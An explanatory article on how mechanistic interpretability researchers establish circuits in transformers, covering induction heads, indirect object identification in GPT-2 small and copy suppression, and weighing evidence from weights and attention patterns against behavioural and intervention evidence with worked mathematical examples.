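# How researchers establish that a circuit exists in a neural network: evidence from weights and attention patterns, and evidence from behaviour

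## What a circuit is and what counts as evidence for one

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the function's general form, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit a set of example data. Nobody writes down how the trained network arrives at its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work this out by studying the network's internal computation, and much of it is about circuits. A circuit is a set of network components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a specified computation.

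A claim that a network uses a particular circuit can be wrong even when the network completes sentences correctly, because another method may give the same answer on every sentence anyone has tried. Researchers can look for the circuit in the network's weights and attention patterns, and they can test whether the network's outputs match those the circuit would produce. How much either kind of evidence supports depends on the exact claim, which takes some technical vocabulary to state.

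### The parts of a transformer

Most work on circuits in language models concerns the transformer, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text and gives a score to every token that could come next. A token can be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studies models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In such a vocabulary, "Ralph" with a space in front is typically a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph is split into "R" and "alph".

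The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From then on there is one running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Every layer of the network reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. A standard layer does so twice, once with a group of attention heads and once with a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. If $h$ is the residual stream when it enters the layer, then

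$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h').$$

Since every step is an addition, the final vector equals the original token vector plus the sum of what all the components wrote. That is why it makes sense to ask what one component contributed. (A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates the sum; researchers usually fold most of it into the neighbouring matrices.)

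An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. It multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix to get a query, and the vector at each candidate position by another to get a key. Where query and key match well, the score is high. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and these make up the head's attention pattern. The head then takes a "value" from each position, averages the values in those proportions, and writes the result into the residual stream through an output matrix. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, for current position $i$ and source positions $j$:

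$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that the four matrices matter only through two products. The product of the query and key matrices, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product of the value and output matrices, the OV circuit, determines what attending to a token does to the output, so knowing where a head attends is not enough to know what it moves. In these two names, "circuit" has the narrower sense of a pair of matrices inside a single head.

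The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a simple nonlinear operation to each number, such as replacing negative values with zero, and shrinks the result back to the original length. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They have been harder to interpret than attention heads, so Elhage and colleagues worked mostly with small transformers that have no MLPs.

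After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If one token's logit exceeds another's by $d$, the first token is $e^d$ times as probable as the second.

Weights are the entries of the network's matrices. Training sets them, and they are then the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes on a particular input, such as residual stream vectors, queries and keys. The entries of an attention pattern are activations, since they change with the input, although researchers often call them "attention weights".

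### Two example tasks

Induction is the continuation of a repeated sequence. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the likely next token is "B". This often happens in ordinary prose. For example, after an unusual surname of several tokens has appeared once, its first token is a good predictor of the rest.

The mechanism Elhage and colleagues found for this task needs two attention heads in different layers. The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends one position back and copies information about that token to the current position. The induction head, in a later layer, builds its keys from that information and its query from the current token. When the current token is "A", the query best matches the key at "B", the token just after the earlier "A", so the head attends there and its OV circuit raises the logit of "B". If the current token has not occurred before, the head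 attends to a start marker and contributes almost nothing. Among their small attention-only models, only those with two or more layers had induction heads.

The other task is indirect object identification. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The paper proposes that the model follows three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Duplicate token heads detect the repetition. S-inhibition heads (S for the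 subject, John) steer later heads away from the repeated name. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Including helper and backup heads, the circuit has 26 heads.

A network's computation can be described as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also allow features as nodes, where a feature is roughly a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input. The choice of nodes limits what a circuit can explain. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads, and they report that removing every MLP after the first layer leaves GPT-2 small unable to do the task at all. Their 26 heads explain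 how the model moves information about names, but not the MLP computation that the task also needs.

### Relevance, role and algorithm

"GPT-2 small has a circuit for indirect object identification" can mean at least three things. It can mean that changing certain heads changes the answer. It can mean that a head has a particular role, for example that name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to. Or it can mean that the network runs the algorithm, with its parts depending on one another as the three steps require. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs more evidence. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinctions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, where they call them causal relevance, causal role and mechanistic organisation.

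An example from neuroscience shows that silencing a component can give a misleading picture of its relevance. When experimenters briefly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' song breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted regions downstream, which partly explains the loss of song. A similar problem arises in neural networks. In the indirect object circuit, backup name mover heads normally do little, but they take over the copying when the regular name movers are disabled, so whether a backup head matters depends on the state of the rest of the network.

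Evidence that a component matters for a task does not establish what the component does. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes a case in which the evidence seemed to show that an attention head carried the instruction to add or subtract clock times, but that inference failed. Zeroing five selected heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on other kinds of prompt was 0.486. A simple classifier could read information about the task from the heads' activations, and restoring the leading head's normal activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

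Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209, but a control activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head was moving some broad context between prompts, and the test did not support the claim that it specifically carries the instruction to add. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about eight of fifteen combinations of model and task, and leaves open the possibility that some component carries such an instruction.

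A list of parts and their roles doesn't fully describe an algorithm, because it leaves out how the parts affect one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. Neurons on both sides of the motor cortex were active during the delay, so each side might have sustained the plan alone, or the two might have needed each other. When experimenters silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Both results were needed to show that the two sides are partly redundant and that either can restore the other. Researchers can test the name circuit in the same way. If the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, then disturbing the S-inhibition heads should change where the name movers attend.

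A head's role also shifts with context, so a label based on one task can mislead. Wang and colleagues found induction heads inside the indirect object circuit, where they help signal that a name has occurred twice. Researchers would not have predicted this role from the label "induction head", which describes what a head does on repeated text.

Published work often supports a weaker claim but states a stronger one. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions under which its measurements would support a causal claim. The papers tended to report a good score on some validation measure instead. Two human coders checked a sample of thirty and found a similar pattern, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules. A strongly worded claim can still be well supported. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims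 to Generalise* (2026) discusses a paper that claimed, from ablation and weight analysis, to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. Those methods alone do not establish that claim, but several methods had converged on the finding, other groups had replicated it, and the mathematical setting allowed few alternative explanations.

### What it means for a circuit to exist

Attention heads and matrices plainly exist, since anyone with the model file can print them out, but it is less obvious whether "the mechanism that removes duplicated names" exists. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists how to divide a network into parts as an open problem in the field, and also raises the question of what makes a mechanistic explanation good.

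One view is that a circuit is a real part of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish ontic explanations, which refer to real things, from epistemic ones, which make a phenomenon easier to understand or predict and may use convenient fictions. They hold that mechanistic interpretability should aim for ontic explanations, so an explanation must do more than match the network's outputs. In their terms, an explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's intermediate activations, layer by layer. Two algorithms that always give the same answer are equally faithful behaviourally, but at most one of them might be explanatorily faithful.

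Someone who wants only a useful description needs less evidence. If "the model drops the repeated name" predicts what GPT-2 small will do on new sentences, the description is useful whatever the matrices look like. But a description based only on outputs gives no reason to expect it to hold on inputs unlike those already tried.

*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) takes a position between these two, borrowing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's notion of "real patterns". In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, shapes called gliders travel across the board. The rules apply only to cells, but gliders count as real patterns because tracking them predicts the board with far less effort than tracking every cell. On this view, linguistic structure in a network can be real without corresponding to any hard-coded circuit. Hu and colleagues cite findings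 that fit this view. The algorithm for a task stayed relatively consistent across training and across models of different sizes, while the components that carried it out changed.

Researchers who claim that a specific set of heads is the mechanism are making a claim about intermediate steps, so evidence from outputs alone leaves part of it untested. A claim about the algorithm allows some freedom about which heads carry it out, but the intermediate quantities (which name occurs twice, which one remains) must still appear somewhere inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that the right level of detail depends on what the explanation is for, so even on the ontic view researchers should state how closely a proposed circuit is meant to match the network.

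### Prior and posterior evidence

Prior evidence about a mechanism comes from weights or attention patterns, which a researcher reads before checking whether outputs agree with the mechanism. Posterior evidence comes from outputs that match the hypothesised mechanism's predictions, with or without an intervention on the network. These labels distinguish evidence by its source and are not an established pair in the literature. They are unrelated to the prior and posterior probabilities in Bayes' rule, which describe a degree of belief before and after any observation.

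For induction, prior evidence would include an induction head that attends to the position just after the earlier occurrence of the current token, and an OV circuit that raises the logit of whichever token the head attends to. Researchers test whether the OV circuit does this using the eigenvalues of its matrix, among other measures. Posterior evidence would be that the network continues "A B ... A" with "B", and stops doing so when researchers disable the previous-token head.

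Some methods are hard to classify as prior or posterior evidence. An attention pattern exists only for a given input, so it is less general than a fact about weights. It still counts as prior evidence, because the researcher can read it inside the network without looking at the output. An intervention such as ablation, which removes a component's contribution, changes the network's internals, but the researcher usually measures the effect on the output. The argument is that if the proposed circuit were at work, removing a particular head would lower the score. Another mechanism might produce the same drop, so interventions count as posterior evidence.

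The survey by Barez and colleagues divides the field differently. It calls a study behavioural if it treats the network as a black box and looks only at pairs of inputs and outputs, and mechanistic if it examines the internal computation, including by intervention. This division depends on which parts of the network the researcher works with, whereas the division between prior and posterior evidence depends on what the researcher measures. A few experiments still fall under both kinds of evidence. For example, Wang and colleagues intervened on the S-inhibition heads, then measured the effect inside the network, as a change in the attention of the name movers.

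The two kinds of evidence tend to have opposite weaknesses. Weights show what a component would do if it received the right signals, but not whether it receives them or whether a second component does the same work. Attention patterns can mislead because heads feed into one another. Elhage and colleagues note that an induction head's pattern is very informative about what the model will predict, but doesn't show that the head depends entirely on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Outputs show what the network does on the inputs tried, but not how it produces those outputs.

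### When agreement is weak evidence

How much an agreeing output should count depends on how likely that output was anyway. Bayes' rule makes this exact. In the form that uses odds, it says

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid R)},$$

where $H$ is the hypothesis, $R$ a rival and $E$ the observation. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, carries all the force of the evidence. If the rival predicts the observation nearly as well as the hypothesis does, the ratio is close to one and belief hardly moves.

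Suppose a researcher suspects that a network contains an induction circuit. The alternative is a cruder kind of copying that Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer transformers, where a head attends back to tokens that would plausibly come next and raises their probability. The numbers here are invented. The researcher treats these as the only two candidates and puts the odds of an induction circuit at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. On ordinary text, induction predicts the observed continuation with probability 0.9 and cruder copying predicts it with probability 0.8, since a word pair that occurred once is usually also a plausible pair. On a repeating sequence of random tokens, induction still gives 0.9, but cruder copying gives 0.05 because there are no plausible pairs.

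| Test | Likelihood ratio if the output agrees | Belief after agreement | Belief after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 | about 22% | about 11% |
| Repeated random tokens | 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 | about 82% | about 3% |

Each row starts with a 20% probability for the induction circuit. Agreement on ordinary text adds two percentage points, while agreement on random tokens makes the induction circuit the most likely explanation. It would take about 25 independent agreements on ordinary text to match one on random tokens, and these agreements would not be independent, because the same word statistics help the rival explanation every time. The random-token test also puts the hypothesis at greater risk, as the last column shows.

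For this reason, Elhage and colleagues tested their two-layer model on random tokens. They repeated a random sequence three times and looked at where the suspected heads attended. They described this as probably the hardest test available, because the usual statistics about which token follows which are no help. They examined attention patterns, which count as prior evidence, but the same inputs make an equally hard test of outputs. Bayes' rule treats both kinds of evidence the same way. A copying matrix in the weights has a likelihood ratio, as any other observation does, and the order of the observations does not affect the result.

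The likelihood ratio of 18 holds only against the rival explanation in the example. Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build an induction head. In models that store each token's position in the residual stream, the head can find the right place by arithmetic on positions, without keys shifted by a previous-token head. A network that worked this way would repeat random sequences just as well, so the likelihood ratio between the two designs is about one, however many sequences the network completes. To tell them apart, researchers have to intervene on the previous-token head or examine the matrices from which the induction head builds its keys.

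## Evidence read from the weights

An attention head's weights are the same for every input, so a researcher can work out what the head would do with any token in the vocabulary without running the network on a text. But the head's matrices act on residual stream vectors, whose individual numbers have no obvious meaning. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each head's matrices by the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. The products are tables that a person can read, with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary.

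### From matrices to tables of tokens

Write $t_i$ for the token at position $i$, as a list of zeros with a single one in that token's place. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns $t_i$ into the first residual stream vector at that position, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into logits. In a transformer with one layer of attention heads, no MLP and no normalisation, the logits at position $i$ are

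$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, \left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right) t_j,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads, $j$ runs over the current and earlier positions, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. This equation is exact, because it only multiplies out the sum in the residual stream.

The term $W_U W_E\, t_i$ depends on the current token alone, so it can only represent which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Everything the model does with earlier tokens goes through the heads. In a head's expanded OV matrix, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, the column for a token lists how much each logit would change if the head gave that token all its attention. How much attention the token gets depends on the expanded QK matrix:

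$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(t_i^\top \left(W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E\right) t_j\right), \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

Each entry of this matrix is the attention score for a current token and an earlier one. Together the two matrices describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, each made up of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token whose logit the head changes. In one of their models, "Israel" followed later by "K" raises the logit of "nes", which continues the word "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Some heads attend from the fragment "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph", so that the model can finish a name the tokeniser has split.

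With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read. Picking out the largest entries is useful but can mislead. An entry may be zero only because another head does the same job. Attention scores are also comparable only for the same current token, because the softmax is applied separately for each current token. Researchers therefore want a summary of the whole table.

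### Testing whether a head copies

Copying is the easiest behaviour to summarise, because a copying head maps each token to itself. Elhage and colleagues test for it with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. For an expanded OV matrix, $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens. Attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination if $\lambda$ is positive and lowers them if $\lambda$ is negative.

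Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV matrix

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When the head attends to token 1, it adds 3 to token 1's logit and 1 to token 2's. When it attends to token 2, it adds 2 to token 2's logit and 1 to token 1's. Each token raises its own logit most, so the head copies. The matrix of these effects has eigenvalues $(5 \pm \sqrt{5})/2$, about 3.62 and 1.38, both positive.

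Mostly positive eigenvalues are evidence of copying because they are unlikely by chance. A large random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many that are complex numbers. Elhage and colleagues found roughly this distribution in the OV circuits of their models before training. After training, many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, 10 appeared to be copying heads, which agreed with their direct inspection of the tables. Although the tables are large, finding their eigenvalues takes little computation, because each head passes information through only 64 dimensions and a 64-by-64 matrix therefore has all the nonzero eigenvalues.

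The test can still go wrong. Consider

$$M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so it passes, as $M_1$ does. But attending to token 1 lowers token 1's own logit by 1 and raises token 2's by 2, which is the opposite of copying. This happens because the eigenvectors, $(3,-2)$ for eigenvalue 1 and $(1,-1)$ for eigenvalue 2, are only about 11 degrees apart, and token 1 is a small difference between multiples of them: $(1,0) = (3,-2) - 2(1,-1)$. The matrix doubles $(1,-1)$ and leaves $(3,-2)$ unchanged, so the subtracted term doubles and the result is $(3,-2) - 4(1,-1) = (-1,2)$.

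This can't happen with a symmetric matrix such as $M_1$, whose eigenvectors are at right angles, but the OV matrix of a trained head need not be symmetric. Positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average, because the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which are the effects of each token on its own logit. In $M_2$ these effects are $-1$ and 4, so a token raises its own logit by 1.5 on average even though token 1 lowers its own. Elhage and colleagues therefore call positive eigenvalues strong evidence of "copying on average", not proof. They suggest also looking at the diagonal and at how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. They found that these measures agreed in their models, but were not confident that any of them fully captures copying. In slightly larger models, for example, some heads copy a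 mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, without copying any particular word.

### Predicting a model's mistakes

If researchers can tell from the weights how an attention head works, they should also be able to predict its errors. A single head's contribution to a skip-trigram (an earlier token, the current token and the next token) is how much the current token attends to the earlier one, multiplied by how much the earlier one raises the next token's logit. The current token affects only the attention, so the head cannot score each combination of the three tokens independently.

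Suppose a head helps predict the last word of two idioms, "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit must raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay" whenever it attends to "keep". It therefore also raises the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". If the head gives "keep" half its attention in both cases, and full attention would add 4 to each word's logit, it adds 2 to the logit of the last word in all four phrases.

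Elhage and colleagues call these errors skip-trigram bugs and found them throughout the expanded weights, although they chose the published examples partly because they were interesting. Researchers studying only the outputs would have had little reason to look for "keep … in bay". Nor would they expect this error under a rival account in which the model stores each idiom separately.

But the prediction is about one head, and the rest of the model may cancel the error. For instance, the direct path from the current token could make "bay" less likely after "in". Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much the bugs reduced the model's prediction accuracy, and they left open whether larger models have the same problem.

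### Whether a one-layer model is a list of skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues described one-layer attention-only models as an ensemble of skip-trigrams and bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens), and said that researchers can read both from the weights. Critics replied in an online discussion that this description is false if it means that such a model is equivalent to a list of skip-trigrams, each making its own contribution to the logits.

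A small example proves the point. Suppose a model sees only four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and must predict the last letter at Q. Neither earlier letter helps alone: after A, the answer is T half the time and F half the time, and the same is true after B, C or D. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the amounts that the four letters add to the logit of T minus the logit of F, and let $q$ be the amount that Q adds. The correct answers require

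$$a + c + q > 0, \quad b + d + q > 0, \quad a + d + q < 0, \quad b + c + q < 0.$$

Adding the first pair of inequalities gives $a+b+c+d+2q > 0$, and adding the last pair gives $a+b+c+d+2q < 0$, so no list of skip-trigrams can satisfy both.

A one-layer transformer with two heads can do this. Head 1 gives B a very high attention score and writes nothing when it attends to B. Head 2 does the same for A.

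| String so far | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 raises | Head 2 attends to | Head 2 raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C Q | C | T | A | nothing |
| A D Q | D | F | A | nothing |
| B C Q | B | nothing | C | F |
| B D Q | B | nothing | D | T |

The two heads succeed because the proportions in an attention pattern sum to one. A head's attention to B reduces its attention to C, so the presence of one token changes the effect of another. Elhage and colleagues mention this property of the softmax in a footnote, but leave it out of their reading of the tables.

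The critics concluded more broadly that researchers can't understand a model's weights without knowing which tokens tend to occur together, and should build the data into their explanations from the start. For example, a head might suggest nouns related to those in a news article. On computer code, the same head might attend to programming keywords and write nothing, which switches off its other skip-trigrams. Anyone reading those skip-trigrams one at a time would wrongly expect them to operate in code.

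The reply was that skip-trigrams compete, and that the QK table records how strongly. Similarly, anyone who has a table of how strongly different proteins bind to a target, and knows which proteins are present, can work out which will block which, even though the table doesn't list this directly. The table also covers combinations that nobody has tried, whereas a list of the blockings observed so far may fail on a new mixture.

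The reply also included a warning against explanations that researchers have tested only on a narrow set of inputs. Someone who studies a model only on arithmetic problems may find components that seem to do arithmetic, and then find that the same components mostly do other things on ordinary text. Such an explanation is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where a safety researcher most needs it. One answer was that the induction account has the same weakness to some degree, because it describes what certain heads do on repeated text, and those heads may also do other things by other means.

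The counterexample is correct, and it shows that researchers can't read the entries one by one. The weights still contain the necessary information, because the two full tables and the softmax together determine every output of a one-layer model. But the weights don't provide a short summary that holds for every input. Knowing the data helps researchers find a simpler summary, though a less general one. How closely skip-trigrams approximate the one-layer models that people actually train is an empirical question.

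### Deriving induction from the parameters

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. The later head can use the earlier head's output in its queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). The simplest form of induction needs K-composition.

The derivation starts with a previous-token head in the first layer. At position $j$ it attends to position $j-1$, so the residual stream there becomes approximately

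$$x_j = W_E\, t_j + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E\, t_{j-1} + \dots$$

A head in the second layer computes its attention score from $x_i^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, x_j$. Multiplying this out gives several terms, and one of them compares the current token with the token before position $j$:

$$t_i^\top \left(W_E^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E\right) t_{j-1}.$$

If the matrix in brackets gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens, the head attends to positions whose preceding token is the same as the current one. If the head's OV circuit also copies, the head raises the logits of the tokens at those positions.

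As an example with invented numbers, suppose the text is "A B C A", a match scores 5, a mismatch scores 0, and we ignore the other terms. At the final "A", only the position of "B" follows an earlier "A", so the softmax gives it $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or about 98% of the attention. If full attention to a token would add 3 to its logit, the head adds about 2.9 to the logit of "B" and less than 0.05 to that of "A" or "C". The calculation doesn't depend on which tokens A, B and C are, so the mechanism should work on sequences that never occurred in training, and the random-token test confirms that it does.

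To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices of an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$ and measure the size of the product. For K-composition the score is

$$\frac{\left\| W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \right\|_F}{\left\| W_{QK}^{h_2} \right\|_F \left\| W_{OV}^{h_1} \right\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For Q-composition they transpose $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and for V-composition they replace it with $W_{OV}^{h_2}$. The score is zero if the later head ignores every direction in which the earlier head writes. It is one if each head uses a single direction and the two directions coincide. Random matrices also overlap a little, so they subtract the score expected for random matrices of the same shape.

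In the original study of a two-layer model, researchers found substantial K-composition between one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads. They found no other notable composition. They then applied the eigenvalue test to the second-layer heads. In every induction head, both the matching term and the OV circuit had strongly positive eigenvalues, as the derivation requires.

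The signs of the eigenvalues were a real test, even though Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their large K-composition and then examined the K-composition term. They point out that a large composition score gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues, let alone in the OV circuits. The formula for the score supports this, because reversing the sign of every entry in $W_{OV}^{h_1}$ leaves the score unchanged but makes every positive eigenvalue of the matching term negative. The head would then attend less to earlier occurrences instead of more. The test does have the same weakness as the eigenvalue test for copying.

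### An error in the composition scores

The published composition scores turned out to be wrong. Chris Olah, one of the researchers on the original project, later explained that a bug in the team's software had affected one diagram. To save time on large products, the software used an identity that holds for eigenvalues, which are the same for $AB$ and $BA$ when the matrices are square. It applied the identity to the Frobenius norm as well, where it fails. For example, let

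$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $AB$ is the zero matrix and has norm 0, but $BA = A$ and has norm 1.

The software had accidentally measured how much an induction head builds its queries from the same directions that the previous-token head writes to. Induction heads do exactly this, so the faulty score showed the composition behind induction and hid most other composition. The corrected diagram still showed the K-composition with the previous-token head, but also showed that two of the induction heads rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

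The central mechanism therefore still holds, but the claim that these heads use a single preceding token was wrong. A head that also receives information about earlier tokens can match a longer phrase. The random-token test could not have exposed the mistake, because heads that match one token and heads that match three both continue a repeated random sequence. The mistake was in the analysis of the weights, and only a correct calculation from them revealed it.

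### How far the argument reaches

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives six arguments for the view that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's tendency to predict tokens better the more text precedes them. One argument is that a researcher who trusts an analysis of the weights showing that certain heads perform induction can work out how those heads affect the model's behaviour without running an experiment. An induction head searches the preceding text for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The head has more to search as the text grows, so it should help more with later tokens.

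The argument shows that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but not how much. Olsson and colleagues rate it as strong support for some contribution in small models. They rate it as weak support for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, even in small models without MLPs, and give no rating for that claim in larger models. Supporting that claim requires ruling out other mechanisms. In a two-layer attention-only model, the only other candidate they see is simpler copying, but one-layer models also do this and show much less in-context learning. Larger models may contain many other mechanisms.

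MLPs are a more basic obstacle because they contain a nonlinear operation, and researchers can multiply out a path through a network only if every step is linear. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers can still use the weights to compute which tokens excite an individual neuron (a hidden unit of an MLP) directly, which tokens excite it when a given head attends to them, and, in the last layer, which logits it changes. But researchers can't combine these results into one table for the whole network. Because MLPs also supply the inputs of many heads, Elhage and colleagues estimate that matrices alone can explain less than a third of a standard transformer's parameters.

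Olsson and colleagues say they could not reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLPs. In those models, they define an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens, using measures such as a prefix-matching score. Researchers who call a head in a large model an "induction head" are therefore usually relying on its behaviour, even though the mechanism the term refers to was identified from weights.

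Layer normalisation causes a smaller problem. It rescales activations by an amount that depends on the input, so researchers can't fold the rescaling into the weights. Along any one path, the rescaling multiplies the result by a positive number, so the sign stays the same. But the amount can differ between layers, so researchers can't reliably tell from the weights which of two paths through different layers has the larger effect.

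The same behaviour can have a different signature in the weights. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues found evidence of the position-based route to induction, which they call pointer arithmetic. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that occurrence's position to the current token. The induction head uses the copied position in its query, shifts it forward by one, and attends to the token there. This route uses Q-composition with a duplicate-token head, whereas the other uses K-composition with a previous-token head. A search for the K-composition signature would miss it, so a model without that signature may still have an induction circuit.

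### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

This kind of analysis is sometimes possible in models with MLPs. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one head in GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and claimed to describe its main role across the model's whole training distribution. Earlier work had found that this head makes the right answer less likely on some tasks, including indirect object identification.

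They propose that the head reduces indiscriminate copying. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers start to predict "love" because the word has already appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

To test this on weights, McDougall and colleagues had to account for the first-layer MLP, which changes each token's vector considerably before it reaches later heads. They ran every token in the vocabulary through this MLP separately and used the results in place of $W_E$. Deleting the original embeddings after the first MLP slightly improved the model's predictions (average loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044), so the later layers evidently do not depend on them. The calculation includes a nonlinear step but uses no text.

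They then computed the OV table. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, each token should lower its own logit more than almost any other. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. In a vocabulary of about 50,000, a random token would be among those ten about 0.02% of the time. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, tokens that received more than a tenth of the head's attention were among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

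For the QK table, McDougall and colleagues built the query from a token's unembedding vector, the direction in which earlier layers write when they predict that token. They built the key from the same token's appearance in the text. In 95.72% of rows, the predicted token's highest attention score was for its own earlier appearance. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the head might have been matching identical tokens. To check this, they built both the query and the key from tokens as they appear in the text. The match was much weaker, which indicates that the head responds to predictions. A duplicate token head showed the reverse pattern.

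These percentages describe what the head would do with clean, artificial inputs. To find out how much of its real behaviour the mechanism covers, they removed everything else the head does. They let it act only on the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and of its output they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it was attending to. They compared this with replacing the head's whole direct contribution by its average. The score was

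$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}},$$

where $\overline{D}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normal output and the altered output. This quantity measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero if they are identical. The mechanism preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. Restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1%, and restricting only where it reads from preserved 95.2%.

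The 76.9% figure gives weaker support to the account read from the weights than it seems to. The rule for choosing the 5% of tokens came from running the model and reading its intermediate predictions, not from the QK matrix. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated attention from the unembedding directions alone, as the QK analysis suggests, they recovered only 25% of the effect. They reached 61% after including related words and fitting two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The head's real queries contain other information that affects its attention, but the researchers could not identify it.

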